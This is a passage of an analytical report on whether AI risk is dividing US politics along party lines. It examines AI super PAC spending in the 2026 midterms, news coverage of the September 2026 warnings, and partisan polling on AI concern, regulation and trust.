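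Separating primary spending from general-election spending requires some estimation. For Leading the Future, the early July totals in Citation Needed's *Networks* provide a rough dividing line, although some states hold their primaries in August and some money for November was spent earlier. Public First backed few enough candidates to sort them individually. Citation Needed lists Public First's $960,000 for Rhett Marques, an Alabama Republican, as general-election spending, and the table assumes the same for its $570,000 for Brian Poindexter, a Democrat.

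| Network and stage | For Democrats | For Republicans | Larger share | Opposition, counted apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, whole cycle | $10.3M | $18.8M | 65% Republican | $8.2M against a Democrat |
| To early July, mostly primaries | $7.2M | $9.3M | 56% Republican | About $8M against the same Democrat |
| After early July, mostly general | $3.1M | $9.5M | 75% Republican | Almost none |
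| Public First, whole cycle | $17.9M | $7.0M | 72% Democratic | $1.4M against Republicans |
| Primaries | $17.3M | $6.1M | 74% Democratic | $0.8M against Republicans |
| General election | $0.6M | $1.0M | 63% Republican | $0.6M against a Republican |

Leading the Future's money moved toward Republicans during the year. The Republican share of its later spending is so close to the threshold that rounding could put it on either side. Transformer's *Think Big* gives a slightly higher count of Think Big's spending from December 1, which would lower the share to about 74 percent. Much of the movement came from the network's support for Graham, which rose from $1.2 million in early July to $5.2 million. Without Graham, the Republican share after early July would be 64 percent.

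Even the 65 percent for the whole cycle exaggerates the network's preference for Republicans. The lead committee had sent each of its two party arms $20 million by the end of June, judging by Transformer's *Leading the Future* and Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. In the end the network spent almost as much in Democratic races ($18.5 million) as in Republican ones ($18.8 million). The supportive spending looks lopsided because Think Big spent $8.2 million attacking one Democrat, Alex Bores.

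The same candidate accounts for Public First's lean toward Democrats, who received 72 percent of its money, because Jobs and Democracy PAC spent $15 million supporting him. Without that money, Public First would have given $2.9 million to Democrats and $7 million, or 71 percent, to Republicans.

Undisclosed spending could also change the result. Another $3.2 million for Democrats would have raised their share of Public First's spending above 75 percent, and Carson said in the spring that the group's parent nonprofit had more than $50 million. Leading the Future would have needed to spend about $12 million more for Republicans to pass the same threshold.

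### The fight over Alex Bores

Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Sledge counted $21.3 million that the two networks spent for and against him. Transformer's later figures total $23.2 million because they include more of the spending in his favor. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

Leading the Future got the result it had paid for, and other legislators may now hesitate to write a frontier AI bill. But it would be hard to show that the attacks caused Bores's defeat, since Public First spent nearly twice as much on the other side. Public First lost its largest investment of the year, although the winner shared some of its concerns. Bores said in an interview quoted by Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of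 AI."

The race is very weak evidence of whether AI money is dividing by party. The district is so Democratic that the primary winner was almost certain to win in November, so neither network's spending could have helped Republicans. Under the threshold, the $15 million counts as support for the Democratic Party, which is technically correct but misleading, because the networks were fighting over which Democrat should hold the seat.

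### Why donors give to both parties

A network may give to both parties because AI has not become a partisan issue and the network can find allies in each, or because its donors are hedging. A company that expects one party to turn against it still has reason to support that party's dissenters and to stay on good terms with whoever might control Congress next. Oil and gas companies, for example, kept giving to some Democrats as climate change divided the parties.

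Bipartisan giving is fairly weak evidence against AI risk becoming a party issue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network of AI donors has a 90 percent chance of giving substantial sums to both parties if the issue is not dividing along party lines, and a 60 percent chance if it is. An observer who began with even odds and then saw the network give substantial sums to both parties should lower the probability of a party divide only to 40 percent.

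Some of the spending fits the idea that AI has not split along party lines. Both networks backed Kevin Hern, a Republican running for Senate in Oklahoma. Public First spent $808,000 on him, and American Mission (2026) reported one payment of about $102,000 in a June filing. The networks may have read his views differently, or both may have wanted goodwill from a likely senator. Either way, voters could not have inferred Hern's position on AI risk from who paid for the ads.

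The ads themselves would not have taught voters much about which party is more worried about AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), an analysis for the investigative group Bellingcat, covered more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future's network praised Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, for having "fought back against MAGA," and promoted Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, as a "MAGA warrior." These are strong party cues, but they concern Trump rather than AI.

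Attacks in general elections are better evidence of party preference than support in primaries, because they hurt one party and help the other. The two networks spent $9.6 million opposing candidates, but only $600,000 of it went into a race between the parties, where Jobs and Democracy PAC opposed Representative Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican. The rest went into primaries. Donors who saw AI safety as a Democratic cause, or opposition to it as a Republican one, would probably have spent more on defeating the other party's nominees.

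*Hard Reset Predicts 11 Crucial Midterm Races* (Shultz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, whose company owns xAI, gave more than $400 million to help Republicans in the midterms. That is about six times what the two AI networks spent on all candidates, and counting it as AI money would make the total overwhelmingly Republican. But Musk already supported Trump and other Republicans in 2024 for reasons that had little to do with bills on frontier AI, and in September 2026 he joined the call for a slowdown. His donations are therefore better evidence of his party loyalties than of a party split over AI risk.

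### The crypto industry's example

Leading the Future's founders modeled it on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, and the two groups share a strategist. Fairshake spends modest sums on likely winners in both parties and very large sums against a few opponents. This gives lawmakers with little interest in crypto a reason not to oppose the industry. In 2025, Congress passed a law on stablecoins, a kind of cryptocurrency, with votes from both parties.

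Crypto money still leaned heavily toward Republicans in 2026. White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, counted $125.5 million to help Republicans and $45 million to help Democrats, a Republican share of 74 percent. That share is not quite comparable to the AI shares because it includes attacks on the other party's candidates. Fairshake's affiliates spent heavily to keep Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat, from returning to the Senate, so an old quarrel with one candidate accounts for a good part of the imbalance. Bipartisan networks can evidently end up with lopsided spending without deciding to favor a party. Leading the Future's late spending on Graham is a smaller example.

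The model also makes a network look more effective than it is. A Fairshake spokesman said it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. According to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races where they were clear or likely favorites and 10 of the 18 competitive races. About half of Fairshake's money went to losing campaigns.

Leading the Future seems to have followed the same approach in the primaries. Fox News reported that the group advertised a string of wins in the spring and then promised $1.5 million for three candidates in reliably Republican House districts. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* pointed out that the group's winning candidates in the March primaries had run in races that were never close.

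### Avoiding the contested races

By late October, only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections, according to Sledge. The networks had spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Leading the Future had put $7.4 million into the general election by October 26, although it had $34 million in cash.

Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated public anger about data centers. On this account, the networks held back because their support had become a liability. That is plausible, but they may also have wanted to avoid taking sides in the fight for control of Congress. Helping to defeat a candidate in one of the closest races could antagonize the party that wins control, while a small donation in a safe seat earns some goodwill without that risk.

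Both explanations have to account for the exception in South Carolina, where Leading the Future made its largest bet of the general election on Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline," according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The state had not elected a Democratic senator since 1998.

### Who won in November?

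Stan, citing a tally by Fortune, reports that most Republicans backed by either AI network lost in the closest races. White (2026) reports in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. That count mostly reflects crypto money, since crypto groups spent $170.5 million in the whole cycle and AI super PACs spent about $79 million, including roughly $15 million from committees outside the two main networks.

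Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts." Leading the Future did not achieve much in November, but Public First's statement leaves out the defeats of candidates it backed itself, including Bores and many of its Republicans. In July, a Leading the Future spokesman had said the group had a longer-term aim, to build a "deep bench of pro-innovation champions." By that standard, members who won safe seats with its help count as successes, even if they would have won anyway. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

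The midterm results are weak evidence that voters punished candidates for taking AI money, because Republicans would have lost many close races in such a bad year for their party whoever had funded them. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* shows that the two main Republican super PACs, which support the party's House and Senate candidates, had only 3 to 4 percent of their general-election money on the winning side, compared with 22 percent for Fairshake's Republican arm. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) does credit anger over data centers with helping Democrats in key races, and voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

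To isolate the effect of AI money, one would need to compare Republicans who took it with similar Republicans who did not. Even a clear effect might reflect voters' concern about electricity bills more than fear of catastrophe. The results are therefore good evidence that AI money could not overcome a Democratic wave, but weak evidence about how AI risk affects votes.

### The reading, and what would show realignment

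Campaign money is *not sorted* as of December 2026. Neither network gave 75 percent of its supportive spending to one party over the whole cycle. This finding is firmer than the same finding for votes in Congress, because there was plenty of spending to examine. Undisclosed money could still change the figures, and neither network existed in 2024, so there is no earlier election to compare.

The Democratic victory makes campaign donations a better test of whether AI risk is becoming a party issue. Donors who want access usually give more to the party in power, so Leading the Future would probably move toward Democrats in 2027 and 2028 even if AI risk were dividing the parties. If its Republican share instead rose above 75 percent while Democrats controlled Congress, the desire for access would not explain the increase. A shift toward Democrats would be harder to interpret, because the network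 could have found more allies there or could just want meetings with committee chairs.

Public First already agrees with the Democratic leaders' general message, so a higher Democratic share would be less surprising. That increase would mean more if Public First also stopped supporting Republicans such as Hern, or began to attack Republican general-election nominees who were open to safety rules. Calculating each network's share with and without its largest race would help avoid another result like the one Bores produced. If removing one candidate reverses the lean, the threshold should not count as met.

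Transfers within the networks might give the earliest warning, because they happen before any ads appear. Leading the Future gave equal sums to its Democratic and Republican arms through June 2026. Super PACs that report quarterly in election years report twice in other years, so their figures for the first half of 2027 should reach the FEC by the end of July. If those figures show that Leading the Future has stopped funding Think Big, or that Public First has stopped funding Defending Our Values, it would suggest donors had given up on one party more than a year before the next election.

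## Do news media attach party labels to AI risk?

When the heads of AI companies warned of catastrophe in September 2026, several national outlets presented the story as a dispute between President Trump and those executives, not between Republicans and Democrats. Studies of earlier coverage found that conservative and liberal outlets emphasized different dangers. But those studies mostly compared outlets and rarely examined the politicians in the stories, so there is less evidence on party cues than on votes or money.

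### How to measure party cues in the news

*Politicization and Polarization in Climate Change News Content, 1985-2017*, by Chinn, Hart and Soroka, measured how often politicians appeared in climate stories and how much the language around Democrats differed from the language around Republicans. It covered about 62,000 articles from 11 newspapers, found by searching for terms such as "global warming" and "greenhouse gas."

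For the first measure, a computer counts words from three lists. The Republican list includes "Republican," "GOP" and "conservative," the Democratic list includes "Democrat" and "liberal," and the list for scientists includes "scientist," "research" and "professor." General words suit a 30-year period because the leading politicians change, but they produce some false matches. For example, "a conservative estimate" would count as a mention of Republicans.

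The same researchers later applied the second measure to the pandemic. Hart, Chinn and Soroka (2020), in *Politicization and Polarization in COVID-19 News Coverage*, took 200-word passages that mentioned one party but not the other, and deleted the party names and politicians' first names. A program called Wordfish then gave each passage a position on a single scale, based only on its words. The model behind Wordfish is roughly:

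log(expected uses of a word in a passage) = passage effect + word effect + (word weight × passage position)

The passage effect accounts for differences in passage length, and the word effect accounts for how common each word is. A word has a large weight, positive or negative, if it appears mainly at one end of the scale. The program finds the weights and positions that best fit the word counts, without information about which party each passage mentions. The researchers then subtract the average position of the Democratic passages from the average position of the Republican ones. They call this difference polarization, although it measures differences in language rather than opinion.

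As with Congress's tweets about COVID-19, a language gap doesn't necessarily mean that the parties disagree. The method also discards passages that mention both parties, where a reporter is most likely to contrast them.

### The climate and COVID-19 results

According to the Center for Political Studies, news coverage of climate change began to mention politicians more often than scientists in the 2000s, and the language around the two parties grew more distinct over the whole period studied. In the later years, the average newspaper article mentioned politicians 1.33 times.

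COVID-19 coverage mentioned politicians at a similar rate almost immediately. Hart and colleagues analyzed 6,985 stories that ran in major newspapers and on the ABC, CBS and NBC networks between March 1 and May 26, 2020, and mentioned the disease at least three times. The newspaper articles averaged 1.59 mentions of politicians, about 20 percent more than the climate articles. These mentions rose sharply between March 6 and 13, and newspapers then continued to mention politicians more often than scientists.

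On network television, by contrast, politicians and scientists appeared about equally often when the researchers used general word lists. When they added the names of prominent people, such as Trump and the government scientist Anthony Fauci, scientists appeared more often, so the choice of words to count can evidently change which group seems to dominate.

The language gap was statistically significant in all three months, in newspapers and on television. But the words behind it mostly distinguished Republicans in the federal government from Democratic governors and local officials, so the measure largely reflected which offices each party held.

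A count of AI coverage would have the same problem. Republicans hold the White House, while Democratic governors signed all three state laws on frontier AI, so different words would appear near each party's name even if the president and the governors agreed. The word list for scientists would also need changes, because "research" would match every mention of a company's research staff. Chief executives would need their own list, because many of the best-known warnings come from them.

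### What different outlets have emphasized

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) is the study that comes closest to isolating AI risk. Its American sample has 7,893 articles from 69 outlets, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The study used a language model to identify the harms in each article and sort them into seven categories, and took each outlet's political leaning from the website Media Bias Fact Check. The table shows the share of articles that covered four of these categories.

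| Type of harm | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Right-leaning outlets covered discrimination more often than left-leaning outlets did, but they often meant discrimination against conservatives. Their stories on malicious use included fears that the government would make AI "woke." Left-leaning outlets wrote about far-right propaganda and about lending software that discriminated against people of color. Very few of their articles on misuse discussed AI helping with biological weapons.

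About 20 percent of the American articles fall into the category most relevant to AI risk, which covers AI safety and system failures. Allaham and colleagues found no politicized language in this category. Right-leaning outlets focused on extinction and loss of human control, while left-leaning ones were more concerned with unreliable chatbots and weak guardrails. So when the president dismissed warnings of extinction and loss of control in 2026, he was not simply repeating what conservative media had been publishing.

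That contrast rests on examples, not a count of catastrophe stories. Right-leaning outlets supplied only 5.8 percent of the American sample, or roughly 460 articles. Across the six countries in the study, the researchers could retrieve only 17.5 percent of the articles they had selected, partly because of paywalls, so subscription newspapers are probably underrepresented.

Studies of general attitudes to AI are less useful. *Partisan Media Sentiment Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2023) analyzed 7,840 articles and found more aversion to AI in liberal outlets than in conservative ones, which it connected to concern about social bias. The articles were published between May 2019 and May 2021, according to PsyPost (2023), so they predate ChatGPT. Paluch (2026), in *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence*, examined 14,752 articles from 14 outlets between 2018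 and 2024. Their tone became slightly more negative, and the decline did not differ by political leaning. The results are compatible, because liberal outlets could have started out more negative and changed at the same rate as the others.

In *Recognize the bias?*, Shaikh and Moran (2022) studied 451 articles from 23 American outlets and concluded that an outlet's partisanship shapes its coverage of facial recognition. Facial recognition raises questions about policing and discrimination, on which the parties already disagreed, so this finding is a poor guide to coverage of AI risk.

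An outlet's political leaning also isn't a party cue in itself, because a conservative website can publish a frightening article about AI without telling readers what any Republican thinks. Hansen (2026) comes closer to measuring cues in *Woke AI is a big threat to free speech*, which analyzes Fox News coverage since ChatGPT's release in 2022. Hansen found that Fox presented AI risk mainly as a Chinese threat, as overreach by "the Left," and as a matter of individual responsibility. Viewers would learn from the theme of overreach that their political opponents were part of the danger, but not that the danger was imaginary. The study covers only Fox, so it can't show how the channel differs from its competitors.

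A news channel might describe the same AI rule differently depending on who is president. AllSides, which rates media bias, argues that Fox described a Democratic AI policy as "control" but presented a Republican one as a way for America to win.

The clearest party labels are on data centers, which are a separate dispute from AI risk. Fox personalities blamed "far-left activists" and China for opposition to data centers, according to a July 2026 study listed in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Centers* by Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group. In October, the group reported that Fox's favorable coverage of data centers had risen 420 percent after a Republican memo about the midterms. A percentage that large can come from a small starting number, and the order of events doesn't prove that the memo caused the change.

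Newspapers may have had few occasions to link AI risk to a party. *Disappointment or hype?* found that three leading American dailies emphasized everyday uses and current effects over speculation about the future. Ipsos' *People are split on whether news coverage of AI is favorable* reports that perceptions of AI coverage do not differ widely by party, unlike perceptions of economic coverage.

None of these studies covers podcasts or posts by members of Congress, and most of the articles in them appeared before 2025. The analysis of potential presidential candidates' posts in 2026 is only a partial substitute, because it covered only Democrats and counted posts about technology in general.

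### The September 2026 warnings

In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, posted a warning about AI that spread widely. Amodei called for a slowdown around September 12, and Trump dismissed the warnings on September 13.

At first, coverage of the warnings had little to do with parties. Fortune (2026) attributed the reaction to Coxon's post partly to its timing, after the public had turned against data centers in February and March. Conservative outlets disagreed about him. Fox's Bret Baier interviewed Coxon, who called AI "possibly the most dangerous technology that humanity has ever created." By September 10, The Daily Wire was attacking Coxon's motives and technical background and complaining about how much coverage he got.

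The table compares the headlines and published summaries of later stories.

| Outlet | Date | Who was set against whom |
|---|---|---|
| CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* | About September 12 | Amodei alone, with no politician |
| PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) | September 13 | Trump against unnamed "negative forces" |
| NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) | September 13–14 | Trump against industry leaders |
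| CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* | About September 14 | Trump against industry leaders |
| Sorace and Price (2026), in *Trump blasts AI ‘conspiracy’ as Altman, Amodei warn of dangers* (Fox News) | September 14 | Trump against Altman and Amodei |
| PBS News' *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls* (2026) | September 14 | Trump against Amodei and others in the industry |
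| Basu (Axios) | September 14 | Trump against Democrats, with Republican exceptions |

Five of the seven stories set Trump against the industry or unnamed critics. They included stories from Fox and NPR, which have very different audiences. This framing gave Republicans a cue from their president but didn't show where Democrats stood. The headlines also left out Trump's acknowledgment, reported in the PBS News summary, that some regulation was necessary.

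Basu's article is the exception, though its details suggest a party dispute less strongly than its introduction does. It names twelve current or former politicians: five Republicans, six Democrats and Bernie Sanders. All the politicians it quotes directly are Republicans, and two of them, Mike Rogers and Josh Hawley, took the danger seriously. It names one company leader, Amodei, and no scientists. The general word lists would find only three or four mentions of politicians in the article, because it mostly refers to them by name.

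Coverage by openly liberal outlets is harder to characterize. NPR, which many conservatives consider liberal, did not present the story as Democrats against Republicans. *The American Prospect*, a progressive magazine, described congressional Democrats as "in hysterics" about saving the world from AI. That is only one magazine, but it criticized its own side's alarm rather than urging readers to share it.

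### Bannon's message against the president's

Steve Bannon wants more oversight of AI, and his daily program, *War Room*, lets him make that case to Trump's supporters. Other conservative hosts and commentators disagree about AI. Media Matters' *Right-wing media figures are split on AI and data centers* reports that some call it an "existential threat," while others want it to keep growing.

This disunity makes the Republican cue less clear, in Levendusky's terms. But Trump's message probably reaches more people. His remarks led national newscasts, while regular listeners to a political program are likely to follow politics closely. If Zaller's account of Vietnam applies here, Republicans who pay moderate attention to politics would mostly hear Trump, and those who pay the most attention would hear both men and split between their positions.

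Bannon also creates a problem for researchers counting cues, because he holds no office and a list of elected politicians would miss him. If they added him to the Republican list, his warnings would narrow the measured gap between the language around Republicans and the language around Democrats. Either choice is defensible, but they should make it before they see the results.

### Does coverage only report an existing division?

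One could object that journalists just describe what politicians do, so party labels in the news add nothing to what speeches and votes already show. The change at CBS fits this view. The keywords on its first story were technology, artificial intelligence and Anthropic. Trump had spoken by the time of its next story, so reporters could hardly have left him out, and the keywords also included Trump and Congress.

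The Daily Wire's article came out at least three days before Trump's remarks in Ireland, so it cannot have been a response to them. It could still have reflected his general support for fast AI development, which was already 20 months old. Trump's remarks also did not determine whether reporters used a party label. On September 14, Basu and NPR covered the same remarks, but one wrote about a conflict with Democrats and the other about a conflict with industry.

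Coverage of COVID-19 shows that timing alone is weak evidence of whether news media cause partisan division or follow it. Newspapers began to mention politicians much more often about three weeks after the parties' messages in Congress were furthest apart. This suggests that coverage followed politics, but there were so few stories about the disease before March that Hart and colleagues could not measure an earlier change. Pew's mid-March survey had already found voters divided by party, so the change in coverage and the division of opinion overlapped. Experiments on how cues change opinion, such as Merkley and Stecula's on climate change, are better at separating cause from effect.

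Even if the objection is right, party labels in the news are still evidence that politicians have divided along party lines, but that evidence is not independent of the speeches and votes the labels are based on.

### A better count

A count that could settle the question would have to separate AI risk from the rest of AI and record what politicians actually said. It could work as follows:

1. Collect every story that uses an AI term at least three times from the same newspapers, broadcast networks, cable channels, partisan websites and political podcasts, month by month from 2023.
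2. Keep only stories about severe or catastrophic harm, and check a sample by hand to remove those that are really about data centers, jobs or chatbot bias.
3. Record the share of stories in which at least one party politician appears.
4. Have two people, who don't know which outlet published a story, code each politician as supporting safety duties on AI developers, opposing them or neither.

The share of stories that contain a party cue is a better measure than the average number of mentions per story. Suppose one story in ten mentions politicians 16 times and the other nine never do. The average would be 1.6, slightly above the figure for COVID-19, even though 90 percent of the stories contain no party cue.

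"Regularly present" could then mean that politicians appear in at least half of AI-risk stories for two quarters in a row. "Opposed messages" could mean a gap of at least 50 percentage points between the parties in support for safety duties, the same threshold as for votes. Both thresholds are judgment calls. A random sample of 400 stories would be enough to estimate the share in which politicians appear to within about 5 percentage points.

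The count would also need a comparison issue. Cable channels have increasingly diverged in both topics and language, according to Knowledge at Wharton. In 2024 Fox devoted 60 percent of its coverage of the parties to Democrats, and MSNBC did the reverse, according to the University of Colorado Boulder (2025). If these channels differed no more on AI risk than on an issue such as aviation safety, the difference would be little evidence that AI risk is becoming a party issue.

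Basu's article shows how much coding choices can affect the measured gap between the parties. Three of the five Republicans (Rogers, Hawley and John Thune) wanted some action on AI's dangers, as did all six Democrats and Sanders, which makes the gap 40 percentage points. Adding Trump's adviser David Sacks to the Republicans would raise it to 50. Leaving Sacks out and counting Mike Johnson as a supporter of action, because he wanted a summit on safety, would lower it to 20.

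### The reading

News coverage of AI risk is *partly sorted* as of December 2026. This reading requires only that opposed party messages appear now and then, and September's coverage contained some. The coverage is not *sorted* because the more common story that month had a Republican president on one side and company executives on the other.

This reading is less certain than the others because it relies heavily on a few days of coverage, and on headlines more than full transcripts. If politicians were mostly absent from AI-risk stories before and after that week, *not sorted* would be more accurate. The reading would be too low if Fox and MSNBC broadcast opposing party messages every night that September.

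Politicians will probably appear more often in news stories about AI risk in 2027, because Democrats will control congressional committees and can hold hearings on AI. That increase alone should not be taken as a sign that AI risk is becoming a party issue in the news. For that, Republican and Democratic politicians would have to regularly give opposite answers about safety duties in stories that are not about data centers.

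## Have voters divided as their parties have?

Republican and Democratic voters largely agree that advanced AI is dangerous and needs safety rules, but they disagree more about whom to trust. In 2024 Democrats were no more suspicious than Republicans of the AI companies or the federal government, but by 2026 they were more suspicious of both.

### Four opinions that polls mix

Concern about AI is a general unease, which may come from electricity bills or cheating in schools. Belief in catastrophic risk is the view that AI could severely harm humanity. Support for regulation means wanting rules, for whatever reason, and trust means confidence that companies will develop AI responsibly or that the government will regulate it well. These opinions don't have to go together. For example, a Republican might think AI could kill millions, want strict tests and trust Trump to run them, while a Democrat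 might dislike chatbots and never have thought about a catastrophe.

The best samples in the table below come from Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025), Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues' *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), also from Pew, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). All three used panels meant to represent all adults. The other polls are rougher guides. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, by Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, reports a University of Massachusetts Amherst poll, and Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026) covers a survey of 1,007 likely voters. Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025) comes from a progressive advocacy group, and Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* covers a poll by the AI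 Policy Institute, which favors regulation. An advocacy group can word each question fairly and still favor its own position by choosing which questions to ask.

| Opinion | Answer given | Date | Rep. | Dem. | Party gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | AI's increased use in daily life makes them "more concerned than excited" | 2023 | 59% | 46% | 13 points | Pew Research Center |
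| | Same question | June 2025 | 50% | 51% | 1 point | Pew Research Center |
| | AI's impact on the US over the next 10 years will be negative | Feb.–Mar. 2026 | 35% | 47% | 12 points | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Catastrophic risk | AI will threaten humanity's future | July 2025 | 53% | 60% | 7 points | Eichen and colleagues |
| Regulation | Require safety tests before release | 2026 | 72% | 72% | 0 points | Tech.co |
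| | Create a formal government review of the most advanced models before wide release | June 2026 | 64% | 76% | 12 points | Miami Herald |
| | Government has done too little to regulate AI | Feb.–Mar. 2026 | 53% | 77% | 24 points | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Trust | Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 70% | 54% | 16 points | Gottfried and colleagues |
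| | Same question | Feb. 2026 | 61% | 74% | 13 points | Gottfried and colleagues |
| | Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 60% | 59% | 1 point | Gottfried and colleagues |
| | Same question | Feb. 2026 | 53% | 65% | 12 points | Gottfried and colleagues |
| | Distrust AI companies to "adequately prioritize safety" | Nov. 2025 | 58% | 78% | 20 points | Demand Progress |

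### Concern has changed sides

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* puts the gap on Pew's question at about 15 points in both 2021 and 2023, close to the 13 points that Pew's own figures imply for 2023. By 2025 the gap had closed, because Republicans had become less concerned and Democrats more concerned.

Age accounts for part of this. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that between 2023 and 2025, concern rose among young adults, who lean Democratic, and fell among people over 50. But concern fell by at most 7 points in any age group, and by 9 points among Republicans overall. Age alone cannot explain the Republican decline unless the party's age mix changed a great deal.

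Pew found that 52 percent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, but its analysis of that survey breaks down the answers by age, not party. Annenberg's survey from a few months earlier suggests that Democrats are now the more worried party, by 12 points. But Annenberg asked a different question, about "negative impact", which could cover many kinds of harm. In the same survey, Democrats were also more likely to oppose new data centers nearby, by 19 points, so some of their new unease may have little to do with what AI models can do.

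### The danger and the race with China

Pollsters rarely ask about AI catastrophe, and they publish the results by party even less often. The University of Massachusetts poll found a gap of only 7 points between the parties. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports a September 2026 Politico poll in which 63 percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. That share is too large to have come from Democrats alone, but the parties could still differ substantially. For example, two groups of equal size at 74 and 52 percent would also average 63.

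Politico's respondents were split on whether reducing the danger justified slowing down and perhaps falling behind other countries. Many, particularly Trump's voters, also prioritized staying ahead of countries such as China. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found a similar difference in June, when 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats thought it extremely or very important for the US to lead the world in AI. This 20-point gap is almost three times the gap on whether AI threatens humanity.

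A Republican voter can believe the warnings about AI and still oppose a slowdown. This position is close to the most sympathetic version of Trump's policy, and the parties seem more likely to divide over it than over whether the danger is real. Someone who asked voters only about slowing down would probably confuse the two disagreements.

Support for the trade-off also depends on how pollsters describe it. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that in April a majority of voters preferred stricter rules even if America might lose its lead. "Stricter rules" sounds milder than a slowdown, which may be enough to explain why Politico's respondents were more divided. Opinion could also have changed over the summer.

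### Support for rules

On AI regulation, Democrats and Republicans differ least over safeguards and most over the government's record. In the survey that Tech.co covers, 88 percent of Democrats and 83 percent of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch, and the parties were 1 point apart on not building AI until people can control it. The gap rises to 12 points for a formal government review, and to 24 points when Annenberg asks whether the government has done too little.

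The Annenberg question combines people's views on how much regulation is needed with their views on who is regulating. A Democrat who wants fairly modest rules might still answer "too little" because Trump's administration is writing them. Because of sampling error, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 31 points.

The small gaps between the parties may also be misleading, because almost nobody objects to an off switch when the question doesn't mention what it would cost or who would control it. But voters in both parties also agree on less one-sided questions. Politico's *Poll* (2026), conducted in May, found that only 13 percent of Trump's voters wanted the government to stay out of AI, while about three quarters wanted strict rules or at least broad principles. *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters conducted in mid-September, days after Trump dismissed the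 safety warnings, found that 73 percent of Republicans and 80 percent of Democrats put safety ahead of innovation.

Demand Progress also asked voters what worried them more about regulating AI, and then about regulating business in general. Democratic and Republican voters differed by 9 points on the most common answer about AI, but by 34 and 40 points on the two main answers about business. Republican voters evidently do not yet treat AI rules as ordinary business regulation, though Republican legislators sometimes do, as in the California Assembly's vote on SB 53.

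Voters do not clearly divide by party over preemption either. In the Annenberg survey, only 15 percent of each party wanted the states to lead in regulating AI, while 57 percent of Democrats and 48 percent of Republicans preferred the federal government. Those who preferred the federal government may not want it to cancel state laws, however, and about a third of respondents were unsure.

### Trust in companies and parties

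Republicans and Democrats have diverged in their trust in AI companies, and this change is harder to attribute to question wording. In Pew's surveys, the two parties had the same low confidence in the companies in 2024 and were 12 points apart by February 2026. Axios (2026) reports a similar change in its annual corporate reputation poll with Harris. OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026. The gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X also widened.

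The partisan gap for Anthropic was only 1 point. Earlier in the year, the company had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against using its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. If the parties differed only because Republicans had come to like AI more and Democrats less, Anthropic should have had a gap like OpenAI's. This suggests that people judge these companies partly by their relations with the president, although Democrats may also like what Anthropic says about safety.

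This distrust has not given voters confidence in either party. NBC News (2026) found in March that 20 percent of voters thought Republicans were better at handling AI, 19 percent chose Democrats, and 33 percent thought neither was good at it. In April, Fox News (2026) reported 51 percent for the Democrats and 46 percent for the Republicans. Those figures total 97 percent, so almost no one was counted as choosing "neither," and the poll probably reflects general party loyalty more than views on AI. By July, 51 percent of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, according to Pew Research Center (2026). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a similar result from an October poll, in which few people thought either party had an advantage.

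Not all Republican voters support Trump on AI. In the *Trump and AI* poll, 77 percent of Republicans approved of his work as president, but only 40 percent approved of his AI policy. Another 42 percent were unsure, perhaps because they don't know what the policy is. A clear signal from the party could sway these unsure voters most easily.

### What a new president does to the numbers

The party gap in confidence in "the U.S. government" reversed between Pew's 2024 and 2026 surveys. Trump had replaced Biden as president in between, so the gap could have reversed without anyone changing their mind about AI.

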